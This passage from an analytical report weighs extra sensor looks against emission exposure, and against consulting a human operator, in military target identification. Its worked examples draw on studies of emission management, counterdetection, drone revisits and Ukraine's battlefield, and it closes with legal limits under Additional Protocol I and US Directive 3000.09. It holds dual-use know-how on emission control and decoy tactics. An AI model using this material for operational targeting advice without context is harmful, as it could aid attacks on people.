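In the running example, where a wrongful engagement counts as a loss of 100, a look that is right 90% of the time is worth 12.4 and one that is right 70% of the time is worth 5.2. Suppose the first look uses active radar, while the second uses passive infrared and adds no exposure. Suppose also that losing a crewed aircraft counts as a loss of 200 and losing a drone counts as a loss of 20.

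| Added chance of losing the platform through the active look | Active look, crewed aircraft | Active look, drone | Passive look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.4 | 12.4 | 5.2 |
| 2% | 8.4 | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| 4% | 4.4 | 11.6 | 5.2 |
| 7% | −1.6 | 11.0 | 5.2 |

For the crewed aircraft, the weaker passive sensor is better once the active look adds more than a 3.6% chance of losing the aircraft. Above 6.2%, the active look is worse than no look. The drone should use its radar in every row of the table.

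It would take nine passive infrared looks with independent errors to match the value of one radar look, and looks from the same position would rarely be independent. Repeated looks would also keep the aircraft in view for longer, so their exposure would no longer be zero.

The table treats each look separately, but exposure builds up. A single short emission may give an opponent only a rough direction, while a second one from another position gives a crossing bearing and so a location. The second can therefore be much more dangerous than the first, even if the emissions are identical.

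### Krishnamurthy's model: who should emit next?

One response is to spread the emissions over several platforms. Krishnamurthy (2005), in *Emission Management for Low Probability Intercept Sensors in Network Centric Warfare*, asks which of a group of linked platforms should switch on its radar at each step while the others use only passive sensors.

In Krishnamurthy's model, each platform has an emission level, such as "low" or "high", which is the total emission the enemy has registered from it so far. The platform's own side can't observe this level because it depends on what the enemy's receivers picked up, so it is a hidden state. When a platform emits, its level may change, with known probabilities. It usually rises, but jamming or weapons can also lower it. When a platform is silent, its level stays the same.

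The software infers the threat level from the enemy's behavior. A radar that is only searching suggests a low threat, a jammer or a radar tracking the platform suggests a medium one, and a missile launch suggests a high one. These signs are noisy, so the software updates its estimate of the level with Bayes' rule after each emission.

Krishnamurthy's numerical example includes groups of armoured vehicles with a mobile radar. If a group's level is low and it emits, there is a 40% chance that the level becomes high. The threat then grows at its usual rate, faster or slower. The payoff from emitting combines the quality of the radar data, the cost of using the radar, the threat and the group's defences. It is 10.80 when the level is low and −15.75 when it is high. For a group that starts with a level known to be low, those figures give:

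| Sign after one emission | Chance that the level is now high | Expected immediate payoff from emitting again |
|---|---|---|
| Threat grows at the usual rate | 4% | 9.7 |
| Threat grows more slowly | 25% | 4.2 |
| Threat grows faster | 86% | −12.0 |

The example's other platform type is a powerful ground radar, with a payoff of 11.25 if its level is low and −28.80 otherwise. If there is a 90% chance that its level is low, its expected immediate payoff is 7.2. If only immediate payoff mattered, the vehicles should keep emitting after the first sign and hand over to the ground radar after either of the others.

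An emission's immediate reward doesn't include its effect on later choices, so Krishnamurthy gives each platform a Gittins index. This number comes from the theory of multi-armed bandits, which models a gambler choosing among slot machines. The index is the fixed reward that would make retiring the platform for good as attractive as keeping the option to emit with it. It depends only on the belief about that platform, and always choosing the platform with the highest index is optimal in this model.

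Twenty vehicle groups and three ground radars, each with two possible levels, have 2²³, or about 8.4 million, combinations of levels. The index makes this manageable because the software solves one small problem for each type of platform before the mission. Solving these problems took about an hour for the vehicles and just over six hours for the ground radar. An approximation took less than 15 seconds for both and gave close to the same index values.

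The examples report index values and computing times. Krishnamurthy didn't simulate a battle, so the examples don't show how many platforms the method would save compared with taking turns.

The index relies on several assumptions, including that silent platforms add nothing to their emission level. A vehicle group that is 86% likely to have a high level therefore stays at 86% however long it is silent. In practice, an opponent may spot a silent vehicle with a camera, or lose track of one that has moved. Krishnamurthy sketches an extension that partly addresses this by letting the levels of silent platforms drift slowly.

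The model also assumes that data links carry no risk. Coordination requires little traffic, since the emitting platform needs to broadcast its index only when it hands over. But the silent platforms benefit from its radar only if it sends them the data, and Watling's account of intercepted video shows that such traffic can reveal information to an opponent. The assumption is weakest for drones, which may transmit throughout a flight.

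The model's largest gap for identification is that it fixes the quality of each platform's data in advance. It does not track which object is still unidentified or which platform has the best view of it. At least one platform also emits at every step, so the model never compares emitting with complete silence, although a designer could add silence as an option with a fixed payoff. The method is better suited to choosing which platform takes an active look than to deciding whether any platform should.

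### Emission control at sea

Navies already practise a manual version of this. A U.S. Naval Institute article describes emission control as closer to a dimmer than an on/off switch. A few ships in a group can use their radars and share the tracks with the rest, with a limit on how long any one ship emits.

A warship can also keep only a commercial navigation radar on, the same kind that thousands of civilian ships carry. An opponent can still detect the signal but can no longer use it to tell the warship from civilian ships. Because this makes identification harder, it could put the surrounding civilian ships at greater risk.

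Staying silent also carries risks. The article lists lost awareness of nearby ships and aircraft, lost communication, and greater danger to aircraft when a ship turns off its navigation beacons. A force that forgoes every sensor look to avoid exposure may fail to recognise its own aircraft.

### Estimating the chance of being seen

The exposure term needs a probability of being detected, which submariners have long been interested in calculating. They use the term counterdetection for being detected by the vessel they are watching. *The Integrated Vulnerability Management System* (Watson, 1999) describes a prototype from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory that estimates this probability during a mission.

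The software uses the submarine's speed and depth, the height of any mast above the water, the weather and sea conditions, and the likely sensors on each nearby ship or aircraft. Separate models calculate the chance of detection by radar, infrared, optical and other sensors. Each model takes from under a second to about 20 seconds, and they run at the same time. The operator sees the results on a map and can change an input to test a plan, such as lowering the mast to see how much that reduces the chance of detection.

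This is close to what a sensor manager needs before it raises a periscope for another look. However, Watson acknowledges that the probability of detection doesn't fully capture vulnerability, because it leaves out whether the other side would recognise what it had detected and be willing and able to attack.

The difference between being detected and being lost can reverse a decision. Suppose raising a mast gives a 30% chance of detection, an opponent who detects the mast has a 50% chance of recognising it as a submarine's, and one who recognises it has a 40% chance of a successful attack. The chance of loss is then 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40, or 6%. If losing the vessel costs 200, the exposure cost is 12, just below the 12.4 that a good look is worth in the running example. If the software treated every detection as a loss, the exposure cost would be 60 and the software would decide against the look.

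Watson's prototype was ready for testing at sea but had not yet been tested there. Some of its inputs were also weak, because the software had to infer what sensors an opponent carried and used historical data for sea conditions that the submarine couldn't measure.

Work on radar management under threat has mostly focused on the danger the target poses. Katsilieris (2015), in *Sensor Management for Surveillance and Tracking*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, argues that an operator defending something may need to know whether an aircraft is a threat more than its exact position. The proposed method points the radar where a look should most reduce uncertainty about the threat. In 100 simulated runs of an asset-defence task, it did better than looking at random or in a fixed cycle, and about as well as a rule that reduces uncertainty about the number of targets.

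Katsilieris allocates the radar's time and energy. Exposure may be a reason to look less at the most threatening objects, because they are often the best equipped to detect a radar and act on it. A fighter with a warning receiver may deserve the most attention but also be the worst object to illuminate. A designer could combine the two approaches by subtracting an exposure penalty that depends on which object the radar is pointing at.

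### Objects that provoke a look

An opponent can provoke extra looks with decoys that keep the system uncertain, since that is when it looks again. These decoys don't have to look like real targets, unlike those meant to fool a recogniser. Each look may be worth taking on its own, but together they can do serious harm. If an opponent puts out 20 of these decoys and each draws a two-minute active look with a 1% chance of revealing the platform, the system spends 40 minutes on them and the platform has an 18% chance of being revealed.

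Watling describes two uses of this principle in Ukraine that don't rely on dummy vehicles. Russian soldiers infiltrate in groups of two to five, and when Ukrainian drones search for them in front of Ukrainian lines, the search allows Russian forces to locate and attack the drone pilots and their equipment. Both armies also launch large numbers of cheap flying bombs. These rarely destroy well-defended targets, but they force air defences to respond, which reveals their positions and uses up their interceptors.

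A sensor manager can reduce the damage by factoring in the exposure from earlier looks before taking another, and by starting with the sensor that reveals least. It should also treat a sudden rise in doubtful objects as evidence. If 20 appear where there are usually two, each may be less likely to be a real target, which would make another look less valuable.

### How quickly armies find emitters

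Public evidence on speed is patchy. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026), in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, report that Russian units in eastern Ukraine in 2014 and 2015 often struck targets within minutes of finding them. For 2022, when the front was much larger, some Ukrainian soldiers recalled a delay of nearly three hours, although other strikes came much faster. Speed depended heavily on whether a drone or radio direction-finding had located the target.

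Since then, both sides have prioritised attacking the people and equipment behind the sensors. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans describe how Ukraine attacked the radars that Russia used to trace shells back to Ukrainian guns, and how Russia's Rubicon Centre, a specialised drone organisation, now hunts Ukrainian drone operators and jammers. They don't give a typical time from emission to strike for 2025 or 2026, so it isn't possible to reliably estimate how long an emitter can transmit before being struck.

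Watling's account suggests that staying put is dangerous. He calls electronic interception the most reliable passive means of tracking enemy positions and activity. Reconnaissance drone teams reveal their positions when they transmit, and with up to 1.5 tonnes of equipment they can't move quickly. Opponents have also found and struck pilots who control attack drones through fibre-optic cables, so pilots can be located even when they don't control their drones by radio.

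Intercepting radio traffic also gives an opponent a passive way to find targets when cameras can't see them. In November 2025, fog cut visibility along much of the front to about 50 yards, and Ukrainian drone pilots found Russian vehicles by their radio traffic instead, according to Trench Art's *Fog Blinded Ukraine's Drones* (2025).

### Do uncrewed platforms make exposure cheap?

Losing an uncrewed platform is less serious than losing a crewed one, so a commander who accepts such losses can order a close or active look that would be too dangerous for a crew. The Naval Institute article proposes a crewless ship that uses its radar and sends tracks to crewed ships, which stay silent until they are ready to fire. Watling writes that forces in Ukraine have to assume they will steadily lose moderate numbers of reconnaissance drones.

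But the people who fly the drones are still exposed. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* cites Ukrainian military reports from early 2026 of Russian forces hunting drone operators near Kostyantynivka, in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine has done the same to Rubicon's operators since at least August 2025. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks*, this greatly reduced Rubicon's effectiveness by early 2026, though Rubicon was also struggling with its rapid expansion.

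In the running example, suppose an active look adds a 5% chance of losing the drone, a loss valued at 20. The look's net value is 11.4. If the drone's data link also adds a 3% chance that the opponent finds and kills the team, a loss valued at 200, the net value falls to 5.4. The passive infrared look carries the same data-link risk because the drone still has to transmit the result, so its net value drops from 5.2 to −0.8 and it is no longer worth taking.

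## How does another look compare with asking an operator?

An operator can judge an image the platform has already taken, so asking doesn't require another radar pulse or a closer approach. It does require a data link, the operator's attention and time for a reply. It also gives the system a human judgment instead of new sensor data.

### What each one supplies

Another look adds data about the object, while an operator adds context, judgement and the authority to approve an action. An operator who knows where the friendly artillery is may be able to tell a 2S1 from an M109 in the same image. But if the image is too blurred for the software to tell whether a shape under a net is a howitzer or a lorry, asking an operator won't make the image any clearer.

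Robotics researchers make a similar distinction between looking again and asking. The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends looking from a new viewpoint when something blocks the view, and asking a question when it is unclear what a person wants. *When to Make a Decision* (2026) proposes a robot that chooses between looking from a new viewpoint, inspecting more closely and asking its user. The comparison with combat identification is imperfect because a robot's user knows which object they want, but a military operator may not know what the vehicle is.

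In 2005, Dougherty's panel of the US Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board concluded that recognition software could aid pilots and image analysts but not replace their judgement. It treated designating a target as strictly a human decision. A major reason was that the software tended to label civilian and friendly vehicles as targets. For the near term, the panel wanted radar recognisers to have short target lists, be trained on non-targets and be used with a person, and it accepted a lower detection rate.

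This evidence concerns the software's failures, and testing analysts on the same radar images would make the case stronger. Analysts may also find those images difficult. The panel reported that the Air Force used the Global Hawk drone's visible-light camera first, infrared second, and radar only when neither could collect images, because analysts wanted high resolution. Asking an analyst about a doubtful radar image may therefore mean getting a camera image first.

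An operator's answer is most useful when the system combines it with the software's information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows with synthetic data that handing a case entirely to the operator can be a poor choice when the operator and the software have different information. For example, the software might be able to tell a howitzer from a tank but not friend from enemy, while the operator knows only which side holds the area. If the four combinations of vehicle and side are equally likely, either one alone would be right half the time, but combining their information could give the right answer every time.

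### Adding an operator to the worked example

In the running example, the belief that an object is hostile is 0.80, and a look that is right 90% of the time is worth 12.4. Suppose an operator is right 95% of the time, whether or not the object is hostile, and the operator's errors are independent of the sensor's. After asking, the expected loss is 1.0 from engaging harmless objects plus 0.8 from missing hostile ones, or 1.8 in total. Deciding now has an expected loss of 16, so the operator's answer is worth 14.2. Asking is therefore better than looking unless the act of asking adds at least 1.8 more loss than the act of looking.

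The system can also look first and ask only after certain results:

| Plan | Harmless object engaged | Hostile object missed | Expected cost of errors | Operator consulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look, never ask | 2.0% | 8.0% | 3.60 | 0% |
| Ask without looking | 1.0% | 4.0% | 1.80 | 100% |
| Look, ask only after "not hostile" | 2.9% | 0.4% | 2.98 | 26% |
| Look, ask only after "hostile" | 0.1% | 11.6% | 2.42 | 74% |

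Asking the operator only after a "not hostile" report spares them almost three quarters of the cases. It leads to a lower expected loss from errors than the look alone, but it raises the share of harmless objects engaged from 2.0% to 2.9%, because the operator sometimes wrongly overturns a correct "not hostile" report. It also lets the machine engage after a "hostile" report without consulting anyone, which raises legal questions discussed in the next section. Asking only after a "hostile" report nearly eliminates wrongful engagements but misses more hostile objects.

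Looking and then asking the operator in every case would have an expected cost of 1.80, the same as asking without looking. The look would be wasted because the operator's answer would decide the matter whatever the sensor reported.

Which plan has the lowest total cost depends on the costs of a look and a consultation. Suppose the system can take only one look, at a cost of 0.2. If a consultation costs between about 1.9 and 2.4, the best plan is to look first and ask the operator only after a "not hostile" report. Below that range, the system should ask straight away, and above it, the system should rely on the look. If the look costs more than about 0.6, looking first and then asking is never the best plan.

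Several independent looks could do better than the operator, since looking until one kind of report outnumbers the other by two reduces the expected loss from errors to about 0.4. But a platform can rarely get several independent looks without moving or changing sensors.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends asking when the machine's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking. This is a better rule than Chow's confidence threshold, which would have the system ask about the objects it is least sure of. If the belief about a vehicle under a net is 0.50 and the operator could only guess, asking about it is worth nothing. Asking about the object at 0.80 is worth 14.2, even though the software is more certain about that one.

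### When the operator repeats the software's mistake

The operator's advantage depends on the operator's errors being independent of the software's. Suppose the belief of 0.80 already includes one "hostile" report from the software, and the operator sometimes repeats that report, perhaps because both rely on the same misleading image. In all other cases, the operator judges independently and is right 95% of the time.

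If the chance of repetition is 10%, the operator's answer is worth about 12.4, the same as an independent 90% look. At 50%, it is worth only 5.1. A less accurate sensor that captures the object differently can therefore be more useful than a skilled person looking at the original image.

Operators may also repeat the software's label because they trust it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an experiment on this with participants from the US Military Academy and the general public. They classify aircraft in ten scenarios, answering once before and once after they receive a recommendation. Participants are told that the recommendation comes from either an AI or a human analyst, with testing that is either extensive or still under way, and it may be right or wrong. An armed force could use the same method to estimate how often its own operators copy the software. It could also hide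 the software's label until the operator has given an answer.

### Passing only the hard cases to a person

*Mixed-Initiative Nested Classification by Optimal Thresholding* (Hyun, Faied and colleagues, 2011) models a machine that labels each object true, false or unknown and passes the unknowns to a human operator. The machine measures one property of each object and compares it with two thresholds. It labels the object unknown if the measurement falls between them, so moving the thresholds apart sends more objects to the operator.

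The model assumes that people do best at a moderate workload. If W is the share of objects that the machine passes on and m is the operator's best possible accuracy, then

accuracy = 0.5 + (4m − 2) × W × (1 − W)

With a best accuracy of 95%, this gives:

| Share of objects passed to the operator | Operator's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 66% |
| 26% | 85% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 74% | 85% |
| 90% | 66% |

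Hyun and colleagues searched numerically for the best thresholds. The result depended on where the search began, but the machine and operator together never did worse than a single machine that had to choose true or false. This is easy to achieve, because a designer can always set the two thresholds equal so that the machine passes nothing to the operator. The study used no real operators.

Workload can undo the benefit of a mixed plan. In the worked example, asking only after a "not hostile" report sends 26% of cases to the operator. If the operator's accuracy is then 85% instead of 95%, a "hostile" answer raises the belief that the target is hostile only from 0.31 to 0.71, below the 0.833 needed to engage, so asking can't change the decision. This result depends on the formula's harsh assumption that an operator with almost nothing to do is little better than a coin toss. Hyun and colleagues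 acknowledge that workload affects performance differently depending on the person and the situation.

In *A revisit-based mixed-initiative nested classification scheme for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Chitalia, Zhang and colleagues (2014) added a stage between the machine classifier and the human operator. When the classifier is unsure, perhaps because of noise or a poor viewing position, this stage decides whether to revisit the object. The aim is to reduce the workload of an operator who controls several drones. They compared the modelled error rates of the machine alone, the machine with a person, and all three stages together, and reported that the extra stage was effective.

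How much a revisit stage helps depends on how busy the operator is. Suppose five drones load the operator to 80% of capacity. Hyun and colleagues' formula then predicts an accuracy of 79%. If revisits settle half of the cases that would go to the operator, the load falls to 40% and accuracy rises to 93%. With one drone, the load is 16% and accuracy is 74%, and halving the load lowers accuracy to 63%. The revisit stage therefore makes most sense when several drones share one operator, although the predicted harm at low workload again comes from the formula's assumption that idle people are less accurate.

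### When the operator replies too late

Looking again and asking an operator can also compete for the same fuel. The US Air Force studied this in its Cooperative Operations in Urban Terrain (COUNTER) project. *Operator Aided Decision Processes for UAVs in a Stochastic Environment* (Baker, Girard and colleagues, 2008) describes the project's scenario, where a small aircraft finds objects from about 300 metres up and sends even smaller drones to inspect them from about 30 metres. A remote operator checks the images for a defining feature, such as a weapon, and the controller then decides whether the drone should go back for another look.

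An earlier design used an onboard recogniser for the second look and treated its answer as certain. Baker and colleagues dropped this approach because the small drones carried no such recogniser. They list shadows, glare, noisy data and limited onboard computing power as reasons for not using one.

A drone that flies on while it waits may have to turn back when the answer arrives. Pachter, Darbha and Chandler (2007), in *Sequential Inspection Using Loitering*, point out that the revisit then takes at least twice the operator's delay. If a reply takes 90 seconds, the drone flies 90 seconds away from the object and 90 seconds back, so ten minutes of spare fuel would cover three such returns. If it circles near the object instead, it flies only for the 90 seconds of waiting, so the same fuel would cover six waits, not counting fuel for the second looks.

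Waiting too long also wastes fuel, so Pachter and colleagues used dynamic programming to calculate how long the drone should circle while waiting for a reply. The method works backwards from the last object to find the best waiting time for each combination of remaining fuel and remaining objects, and the drone stores the results in a table. If the reply arrives in time, the drone revisits the object; otherwise it moves on.

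In simulated tours of up to 20 objects, underestimating the longest possible reply delay significantly reduced the number of revisits, but overestimating it did little harm. A designer who is unsure how quickly operators will reply should assume they may be slow. The basic model treats every timely reply as equally valuable, so it measures how many revisits the drone can make, not how many identifications those revisits improve.

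Baker and colleagues tried to account for the value of each revisit. Their controller uses the operator's first answer, the delay, the remaining fuel and the number of objects left. They tested three formulas and a benchmark rule based on the operator's delay, running 100 simulations of each. Under the benchmark, an average of 0.19 revisits per run ended with the operator changing their answer about an object that really had the feature. The highest average among the three formulas was 0.76. But the count includes changes from a right answer to a wrong one, so it is weak evidence that the revisits improved identification.

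### The person classifies and the machine orders the look

*Optimal Human–Machine Teaming for a Sequential Inspection Operation* (Kalyanam et al., 2016) tested a similar division of work with a real operator. A drone with a camera flies over a series of objects, and the operator labels each one a true or false target. The software decides whether and when to use one of a fixed number of revisits, and chooses the height and aspect angle for the second view.

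The researchers measured how often the operator made each kind of error under different viewing conditions, so that the software could estimate when the operator's first answer was likely to be wrong. A "target" answer may need no check if the view was good, but may justify going back for another look if the view was high and oblique.

When the software chose the revisits, the false-alarm rate was 5% and the missed-detection rate was 12%, both significantly lower than for the operator without revisits. In the running example, a team with those rates would be worth 13.1, compared with 12.4 for a single look and 14.2 for the assumed 95% operator. The result comes from one operator, and the error model was specific to that person. Kalyanam and colleagues suggest that other operators could improve as much, but one who makes different mistakes might need a different model.

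The same principle can guide longer missions. In *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013), a drone collects new evidence each time it visits a region, and an operator decides whether something unusual is there. These decisions may be wrong, so the software combines them in a sequential test like Wald's to reach the desired accuracy. The operator is effectively a sensor with a known error rate, so it matters here too whether the errors are independent.

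Kumar, Rajbhandari and colleagues (2023), in *UAV Routing for Enhancing the Performance of a Classifier-in-the-loop*, calculate how long drones should stay at each object to help the operator most. In their model, the probability of a correct answer after watching for time d is

P = 1 − ½ × e^(−√(d/τ))

where τ reflects how slowly the object becomes clear. Watching for a time τ gives 82%, four times as long gives 93%, and nine times as long gives 98%. The gains shrink, so a drone with many objects to inspect should leave each one before the operator is nearly certain. This formula is a modelling choice and doesn't come from tests of operators.

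Researchers have also field-tested systems that recommend where to look next. *Automated Decision Support for Collaborative, Interactive Classification* describes software, sponsored by the US Department of Defense, that suggests what evidence uncrewed vehicles should collect about people or places while an operator directs the vehicles. Its developers tested it for more than three years, in simulation and in the field with role-players, and report that it contributed to the human-machine team's accuracy.

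### Showing a person the same image again

Letting an operator view the same image again is different from taking another sensor look, which collects new data. In *Operator Choice Modeling for Collaborative UAV Visual Search Tasks*, Bertuccelli and Cummings had 36 people each supervise six simulated drones and search aerial images for objects such as a fighter jet or a helicopter pad. Every image contained a target. In some sessions, participants could put a difficult image back in the queue and return to the same image later.

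Without the option to postpone an image, participants found the target in 73% of the images they decided on. With the option and a prompt to use it after 25 seconds, they found it in 80%. When the software automatically postponed the image after 25 seconds, they found it in 78%. Asking a person seems to work better if the person may decline to answer.

Returning to the image did not explain the improvement:

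| Viewing of the same image | Number of viewings | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,499 | 22.7% |
| Second | 311 | 41.5% |
| Third | 72 | 63.2% |

Bertuccelli and Cummings conclude that the option of a second look helped mainly by letting people skip hard images. They also suspect that participants felt pressure to give an answer when an image came back. A second viewing often failed to solve the problem, but this doesn't prove that it makes people less accurate, because the images that came back were mostly difficult ones.

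Postponing also took time. Participants who more often returned to images found a smaller share of the available targets. If an operator can't identify an object, the system should therefore send them a new view or pass the image to someone else, as Bertuccelli and Cummings suggest for skipped images.

### Experiments that compare looking with asking

Liu and Yang compared the two options directly in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026), using a robot arm with a camera and household objects on a table. They set up nine scenes in which the user's instruction didn't immediately identify one object, and ran each of four methods once per scene, for 36 trials in total. One method could both move the camera and ask questions. Two could ask questions but not move the camera, and the fourth chose an object immediately.

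| Missing information | Scenes | Solved by moving the camera and asking if needed | Solved by each asking-only method | Solved by choosing immediately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden or unreadable detail | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medicine the user wanted | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The object was out of view | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Asking failed when the right object wasn't in the image, because the robot could only offer the user a choice among the objects it had seen. Moving the camera couldn't reveal which medicine the user wanted, but it let the robot ask about medicines by name instead of describing "the object on the right with a colorful pattern".

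In the five scenes with a hidden detail, asking took one question per scene, while looking took between 1 and 16 new views and no questions. Across all nine scenes, the robot that could do both took 32 new views and asked three questions, while the two asking-only methods asked eight and nine. The test is small, but it illustrates the trade-off between sensor time and human attention.

Liu and Yang's study probably makes asking seem better than it would be in combat identification. The users knew which object they wanted, so their answers could resolve the uncertainty even if the camera couldn't read a label. A military operator looking at a blurred vehicle doesn't already know what it is. Liu and Yang also excluded cases in which the user and the camera disagreed, which are among the hardest for a recogniser.

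*Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot with a single planner that chooses between asking a person and acting to reveal more. The robot could ask an open question, check whether a particular object was the right one, move an obstacle or pick up its choice. The planner weighed the information it expected from each action against the penalty assigned to that action. Over 70 trials with scattered and stacked objects, robots that estimated their uncertainty succeeded significantly more often than robots controlled by GPT-5.1, a general-purpose language model, without such estimates.

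Zhang and colleagues take a weighted average of the old and new estimates instead of multiplying the odds, to avoid overcounting correlated camera views. Two nearly identical views that each give an object a probability of 0.90 therefore leave the estimate at 0.90, but a view that adds new information changes the estimate too little.

They also gave GPT-5.1 the output of their own vision system, but its performance didn't improve. They attribute most of its failures to choosing an object before it had asked or looked enough, rather than to poor perception.

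## What limits should bind a system that can keep looking?

The law requires a certain amount of checking before an armed attack, whereas a household robot may choose an object without looking or asking enough. But the law doesn't set how many times an uncertain system may look again or what it does when it has to stop looking, so the people who specify the system have to decide both.

### The duty to verify

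The main rule is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57, anyone who plans or decides on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't one. A system that keeps sensing after the decision to fire therefore needs a way to call off the attack.

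When the UK ratified the Protocol, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The US never ratified the treaty, but the Pentagon's Law of War Manual defines feasible precautions in much the same way. It lists factors such as the risk to a force's own troops, the effect on the mission, the likely benefit to civilians, and the time and resources a precaution would take.

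These factors resemble the terms in the value of a look and suggest when an available look becomes compulsory. If a camera already on the aircraft can turn to a parked vehicle in ten seconds and nobody is in danger, the look is hard to dismiss as infeasible. A commander may reasonably decide that a look isn't feasible if it means flying within range of a missile battery. The law leaves room for judgement between these cases. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor in The Hague concluded that commanders must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets, but that commanders and aircrews need some discretion over which means to use.

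Calculating whether another look is worthwhile can't settle the legal question, because the result depends on the values someone enters. If a commander gives little weight to a wrongful engagement, further looks will seldom seem worth taking, even though they are just as feasible.

Taking many looks doesn't prove that anyone has verified the target. Ten radar images from one position may share the same error, and the drones over Kabul tracked the wrong car for eight hours. If a camera could have distinguished a lorry from a rocket launcher, a commander who ordered more radar images instead would struggle to show that he did everything feasible.

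### If doubt remains

Under Article 50 of the Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption.

The Law of War Manual used to deny that customary law contained a presumption that people and objects are protected. Since July 2023 it has told commanders to presume this protection unless the available information indicates a military objective. The UK's declaration applies the presumption about people only when substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. It adds that the presumption doesn't override the commander's duty to protect his own troops.

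As the UK reads the law, the attacker must first use the feasible looks to reduce the doubt, then treat the person as a civilian if substantial doubt remains. For civilians, the law therefore already largely determines what a system should do when it runs out of looks.

The presumption of civilian status doesn't protect the friendly crew in the first section's example, where a howitzer is either an enemy 2S1 or a friendly M109, because both are military objects. The crew depends on its own side's rules of engagement.

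The Law of War Manual treats these duties as binding people, not weapons. Software can't take over the duty to verify, so the people who approve its stopping rule have to judge beforehand whether the software will check targets well enough in the conditions they expect. The UK's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, allows this kind of control. It calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which can mean real-time supervision or setting the system's operating limits in advance.

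### Does more sensing satisfy the US directive?

The US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). President Trump ordered an update within 90 days in *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, signed on 5 June 2026. In late September, Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relayed a Washington Post report that the Pentagon had not yet released the update, so the 2023 text was still the latest public version.

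The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within time, area and other constraints that match its commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

More sensing can help a system stay within this rule, and the provision doesn't prevent the system from looking again until it reaches a limit. Once the system can't finish within the limits, it has to stop or get an answer from an operator, and more sensing can't replace either action. The Department of Defense defines an operator as a person, so a second sensor or recogniser doesn't count. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted this definition because the 2023 text no longer had the word "human" before "operator".

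The 2023 directive also requires systems to "obtain" operator input, whereas the 2012 version required them only to "seek" it. Read literally, the new wording means that a system must not continue if it has asked for input and received no reply, for example because a data link has failed.

Doubt about a target's identity doesn't trigger the provision by itself, because a weapon could stay within its time and area limits while the target's identity is still uncertain. However, Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, points out that the original rule covered only time, and that the new wording allows constraints beyond time and area. A commander could therefore set a maximum number of looks, or a minimum belief, as a constraint.

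The directive also affects the mixed plans in the previous section. A system that asks the operator only after a "not hostile" report can engage on its own after a "hostile" one, which makes it an autonomous weapon under the directive. This classification doesn't make the system illegal. The directive requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but, as an article in War on the Rocks explains, it doesn't require a human in the loop.

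The review doesn't apply to operator-supervised weapons that target equipment to defend crewed platforms against sudden or mass attacks, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in urgent cases. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover a reconnaissance drone that looks six times and sends a wrong label to an artillery unit. Whoever orders the strike still has a legal duty to verify the target.

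### Limits for a specification

The number of looks needs a limit because a sequential test like Wald's can occasionally run for a very long time. The software should count looks by object and by area. If it counts only by track number, the count restarts whenever the tracker loses the object and finds it again.

The deadline should run from the first uncertain result and leave time for whatever step follows the last look. If the system has three minutes and an operator needs 90 seconds to reply, the last look has to finish within the first 90 seconds. The deadline could be hours for a parked howitzer and may be a few seconds for a possible incoming missile.

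The platform needs an overall exposure limit because the emissions from looking at each object add up. A specification could cap the total seconds of radar transmission per flight and set a minimum distance from any unidentified object. The minimum distance also limits how well the system can identify an object. In the earlier camera example, observers identified the type 91% of the time at 1.4 kilometres but only 69% at 2 kilometres. If the system must stay 2 kilometres away and needs better evidence than that, it will often use up its looks without identifying the object, and the designer should know this before the mission.

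The system should also record each look. A useful record would include the time, the sensor and its settings, the positions of the platform and the object, the track number, the raw data, and the system's estimate of the object's identity before and after the look. It should note whether the equipment was working, which the watch team on the Gettysburg didn't know. It should also list the looks that were available but not taken, so that an investigator can judge whether the attacker did everything feasible. The directive already calls for technology and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit.

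### The action when looks run out

The last limit is a stated rule for what the system does when it has used up its looks and is still unsure. Suppose 800 of 1,000 objects are hostile, and the system takes two independent looks at each object. Each look is right 90% of the time. If the two looks agree, the system follows them. They disagree for 144 hostile objects and 36 harmless ones. In those cases the looks cancel out, and the estimated probability that the object is hostile stays at 0.80.

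| Action when the looks disagree | Harmless objects engaged | Hostile objects not engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the likelier class and engage | 38 | 8 |
| Hold fire | 2 | 152 |
| Ask an operator who is right 95% of the time | 4 | 15 |

The sensors and the looks are the same in every row. If the system's last action is to choose the likelier class, 36 of the 38 wrongful engagements come from that choice. The last action therefore determines whether the scheme fails safely. Improving the sensors but still letting the software guess at the end leaves the main source of wrongful engagements in place.

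The operator row is based on a reply always arriving, so the system also needs an action for when none does. If it holds fire without a reply, a failed link moves it towards the second row. If it treats silence as consent, a failed link moves it to the first row, and an opponent who jams the link can cause it to fire on harmless objects.

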